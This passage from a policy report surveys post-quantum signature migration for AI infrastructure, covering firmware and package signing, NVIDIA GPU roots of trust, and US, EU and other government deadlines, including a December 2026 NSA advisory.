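Sigstore's developers have ruled out LMS. In March 2026, Hayden-IO's *Add ML-DSA-44, SHAKE256 algorithm identifiers* proposed a warning against using it at all, because no Sigstore programs would support it. Ruling it out makes sense for a system whose users sign from laptops and build servers. A chip maker with a few controlled signing sites can use LMS much more safely, and the NSA still prefers it for firmware.

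ML-DSA and SLH-DSA do not require the signer to track how many signatures a key has made, so a maker can back up the key and use it at several sites. ML-DSA is more practical for a team that signs many builds a day, but its security depends on lattice problems being hard. SLH-DSA does not rely on lattice problems, and its slow signing hardly matters for a few releases a week, but its signature may not fit in a small boot image.

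With any of these algorithms, anyone who steals the private key can sign as the maker. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates with their private keys, and criminals used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them. A module that requires several people to approve each signature would make such thefts harder.

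### Packages, containers and drivers

AI systems also depend on the operating system, Python packages and many other programs. Red Hat has the clearest record of migration. In 2025 it began signing packages for its Linux distribution, RHEL, with a hybrid of ML-DSA-87 and the elliptic-curve scheme Ed448. Red Hat said RHEL was the only major Linux distribution to do this. Each package also has an RSA signature for older machines. Red Hat's *Verifying RPM packages with post-quantum signatures* says that RHEL 9.7 needs a plugin to check the new signature. Until a machine requires the new signature, an attacker with a quantum computer could remove it and forge the RSA one.

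Fedora, a related Linux distribution, was less far along. Clemens Lang of Red Hat demonstrated post-quantum package signing in February 2026, but the remaining work included hardware modules, key distribution and containers (Lang, 2026).

A container packages a program with everything it needs to run. NVIDIA signs all the container images in its catalogue and says users can check them with standard open-source tools. In October 2025, post-quantum signing of container builds was still a feature request for Red Hat's OpenShift Pipelines.

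Conner names two of the main package registries, npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python), among Sigstore's users. Neither can offer post-quantum Sigstore signatures until Sigstore supports them.

Werner Koch, the main developer of the encryption program GnuPG, sees no need to hurry to adopt quantum-resistant signatures. In *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG* (Koch, 2026), he argues that harvesting data now to decrypt later threatens encryption but not signatures, and that a new signature algorithm is useful only after most people have software that can check it. The second point is also a reason to distribute the checking software early, even if signers wait to use the algorithm.

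Installing and running a GPU driver on Linux can involve three signature checks. The package manager checks the signature on the downloaded package, which Red Hat has shown can be post-quantum. The Linux kernel may check the driver module's signature before loading it, and Lang listed kernel-module signatures among the areas that still needed work. The GPU then checks the signature on the firmware that the driver supplies. On NVIDIA's documented chips, that signature is still RSA or, apparently, P-384.

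## Government deadlines for post-quantum migration

Several governments have set dates for replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, mostly in their own systems. The United States has different dates for different kinds of system, and separate dates for key establishment and signatures. None of the main rules is specific to AI accelerators, so they apply to chip makers and AI developers mainly when they sell to a government.

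### What the US rules require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, agencies must move high-value assets to post-quantum cryptography "by 2030 and 2031 depending on the use case". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 90 days to issue guidance, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), but its director took only two. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, also known as memorandum M-26-15, set three deadlines:

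- the end of 2030 for post-quantum key establishment in priority systems
- the end of 2031 for post-quantum signatures in the same systems
- 2035 for everything else, depending on the risk and on which products are available

Priority systems include those where a breach would do the most damage and those that hold highly sensitive data. Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit a migration plan.

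The 2030 deadline does not apply to signatures or to any lower-priority systems, but many press summaries give a single date for the whole federal transition. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that the order moved the deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030, and The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* gives the same date. The mistake is easy to make because Vought also set a general objective of removing "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030.

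NIST sets its deadlines by algorithm. The final version of its transition plan, IR 8547, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*. An agency may still use a deprecated algorithm if it assesses and accepts the risk. It could therefore run a low-priority AI server with P-384 attestation in 2032, but not in 2036.

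Vought's memorandum excludes national security systems, which handle sensitive military and intelligence work and follow the NSA's list of algorithms, CNSA 2.0. New purchases for these systems must comply from 1 January 2027, and InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026) reports that agencies must by 2030 retire older equipment that does not comply.

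The list includes ML-KEM-1024 for key establishment, ML-DSA-87 for signatures, AES-256, and SHA-384 or SHA-512. In a March presentation, Stern (2026) also listed LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware, and two SHA-3 hash functions for use inside hardware, such as in secure boot. An H100 already uses AES-256 and SHA-384, but its RSA and P-384 signatures and its P-384 key exchange do not comply. Stern expected no major revisions to the list during the transition, and the NSA kept ML-KEM and ML-DSA on it after Anthropic published its lattice result.

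### The NSA's advisory of 2 December

The NSA addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems and to the defence industry. The migration campaign predates the lattice papers, since the NSA (2026) had already announced new migration resources on 1 October.

The passages on hardware matter most for AI chips. The agency wants buyers to give priority to firmware signatures and roots of trust, because their algorithms may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. Buyers should write CNSA 2.0 into their specifications, prefer validated products and check whether their suppliers are ready. They should also make sure that equipment has enough processing power, memory and storage for later changes of algorithm. (Vought's appendix is a poor guide to how much. It puts ML-DSA signatures at about 1 to 2 kilobytes, but an ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4.6.)

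iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* and UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* describe the six steps in the advisory:

1. Make an inventory of where systems use vulnerable cryptography, including for code signing.
2. Upgrade servers to TLS 1.3, turn on its post-quantum settings and remove weaker options.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
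4. Reissue certificates, and sign software and firmware again with the new algorithms.
5. Install vendors' post-quantum updates, and do not leave the old settings switched on.
6. Isolate and monitor systems that cannot be upgraded, and plan how to reduce their risk.

The second step is among the quickest, because many servers need only a configuration change. It would also protect model weights in transit between servers. The fourth step does much less for chips already sold, because re-signing firmware with LMS does not help a GPU whose boot ROM can check only RSA signatures.

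Such a GPU would fall under the sixth step, where the NSA temporarily allows algorithms from its older list, CNSA 1.0. That list includes RSA-3072, P-384, AES-256 and SHA-384, the same algorithms the H100 uses. An agency could therefore keep its H100s for a while, but it would have to isolate them and monitor their traffic.

### What the AI companies disclosed

On the same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement, described most fully in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.) The agencies confirmed that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but did not say which cryptography. After consulting the companies, they concluded there was no immediate and widespread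 threat. They still want faster upgrades because they expect criminals and foreign adversaries to obtain similar AI capabilities.

The NSA's own press release was more alarming, calling the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two documents are compatible if the NSA meant a threat that will grow over the coming years.

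Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* points out that the government has not said whether the discoveries go beyond Anthropic's published papers. The published results could account for the agencies' wording. ML-KEM is already widely deployed, so even a theoretical attack on structured lattices affects cryptography in use. OpenAI's result on 3-SAT, which led to slightly faster lattice attacks, could explain why the agencies referred to several companies. But Matthew Prince's remark about his confidential briefing suggests there may well be an unpublished result too.

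In Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks said he thought a rumour that AI had broken RSA-2048 had prompted the advisory, but he did not claim that the rumour was true. The Block reports that Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, suggested the NSA issued it either because a laboratory had found a faster way to break RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers, or because the agency was generally worried about the lattice result.

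Carter also noted that the NSA still recommends lattice algorithms, which is fairly good evidence that the agency does not think the algorithms are close to being broken. The recommendation is not evidence for or against a secret attack on RSA, because the NSA would want people to stop using RSA whether or not such an attack exists.

Eight companies endorsed faster adoption of NIST's post-quantum standards: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Some of them design AI chips for their own data centres, but NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are not on the list. The administration says it is bringing chip designers and manufacturers into the effort along with AI developers and cloud providers, but the joint statement sets no deadlines or technical requirements for them.

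### Dates in other countries

*Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* (2024, updated February 2026), a table from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, lists programmes in more than 20 countries. Australia's is among the strictest, with a 2030 deadline for the whole transition. The EU's dates come from a roadmap that member states published in June 2025, which also calls for software and firmware updates to be quantum-safe by default by the end of 2030. That target is closer to what AI chips need than a general deadline for encryption.

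| Government | Date | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, civilian agencies | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | Priority systems | Binding on agencies |
| US, civilian agencies | 2035 | Remaining systems | Binding, with allowance for risk and available products |
| US, national security | 1 January 2027 | New purchases | Binding on these systems; reaches vendors through purchasing |
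| US, NIST | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves under NIST's standards | Applies to federal agencies, but not to all businesses |
| UK | Plan by 2028, priority work by 2031, completion by 2035 | Mainly large organisations and critical infrastructure | Guidance |
| EU | First steps by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by 2035 | Member states | Recommendation |
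| Australia | 2030 | Organisations that follow the government's security manual | Binding only where a law, policy or contract requires it |
| China | No completion date listed; submissions of algorithms closed on 30 June 2026 | China's own future standards | No migration mandate listed |

The Czech Republic calls for migrating firmware and software signing "as soon as possible" and allows until 2030 or the early 2030s for encryption. Vought's memorandum puts encryption first. That makes sense for recorded traffic, which is already at risk, but the Czech order suits chips better because signature checks built into hardware take longest to replace.

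A manufacturer selling worldwide may also have to support several sets of algorithms. China is developing its own, and South Korea has chosen two signature schemes and two key-establishment methods that differ from NIST's.

### Whom the rules reach in AI

No US deadline requires a company to put post-quantum signatures in an accelerator it sells to private customers. The most direct pressure on GPU makers is the purchasing rule for national security systems, which they can ignore only by giving up those sales or relying on exceptions. A maker that complied would probably sell the same root of trust to everyone, because designing a separate chip for one group of customers is expensive. But government orders would have to be valuable enough to influence the design.

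Civilian agencies often rent computing power from cloud providers, which need FedRAMP authorisation to serve them. Vought told agencies to agree with these providers on who will migrate what, and CISA and the Department of War will lead the work for FedRAMP providers. The rules can therefore apply to a cloud region that serves governments, but the provider could meet much of the 2030 deadline by upgrading its network connections without changing its GPUs.

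The 2031 deadline for signatures could also cover GPU attestation. Vought's appendix requires device attestation to move to post-quantum algorithms so that nobody can impersonate a device. The passage mentions TPMs but not GPUs. A GPU's attestation report has the same purpose, so an agency that relied on it to protect sensitive data could reasonably apply the requirement to GPUs. It would help if OMB confirmed that the requirement covers them.

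The same appendix tells agencies to avoid "symmetric-key-based protocols" and gives no reason. Taken literally, this would discourage the shared-secret licences that Petrie proposes as a fallback for AI chips. It would also discourage key exchange between processor and GPU that uses a pre-installed secret. The NSA still approves AES-256, so the advice cannot be a general objection to symmetric cryptography.

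The US migration rules mostly don't cover exported chips. The State Department is to help and encourage foreign governments to migrate, but it cannot impose US agency deadlines on foreign data centres. Congress or the Commerce Department could require quantum-resistant signatures through the chip-tracking provisions planned for the defence bill. Without that requirement, a location check could comply with export law and still depend on elliptic-curve cryptography.

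Model developers have the most freedom. A company that serves only private customers has no US deadline for protecting its weights. One that sells to federal agencies may have to meet a contractor rule by the end of 2030, but the White House describes this rule only as covering "certain Federal cybersecurity standards" and policies for disclosing vulnerabilities. Buyers may press companies to migrate sooner. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action* reports that CISA and a G7 working group warned that companies that delay could lose access to public contracts.

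### The dates compared with past migrations

NIST says earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. At that pace, a transition starting in August 2024, when NIST published the first post-quantum standards, would finish between 2034 and 2044. The US deadline of 2035 for ordinary systems is near the early end of this range. Counting from the same date, priority US systems have just over six years for key establishment and just over seven for signatures, and Australia allows about six years for everything.

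Some past transitions took even longer. NIST standardised AES in 2001 but allowed encryption with its predecessor, triple DES, until the end of 2023. Researchers found a serious weakness in the hash function SHA-1 in 2005, and NIST plans to retire it completely only at the end of 2030.

Migrating key establishment could be faster this time because software updates can deliver much of it, as they did for web browsers. The Department of War is looking for commercial encryption software that needs no new hardware, with a target of the end of 2029.

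The deadlines are already tight for hardware signatures. An accelerator designed in 2027 might be sold from 2029 to the end of 2030 and used for six years. If it supported only elliptic-curve signatures, an agency could use the first chips sold in a priority system for three years before the 2031 deadline, and the last for only one. In ordinary systems, the last chips would still have a year of service left when NIST disallowed their signatures at the end of 2035.

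The purchasing rule for national security systems takes effect 30 days after the NSA's advisory, which is too soon for chip makers to design new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a maker that started adding post-quantum hardware in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. NVIDIA has not documented a post-quantum root of trust in any of its GPUs, so agencies that want to buy them for these systems in 2027 will probably need exceptions.
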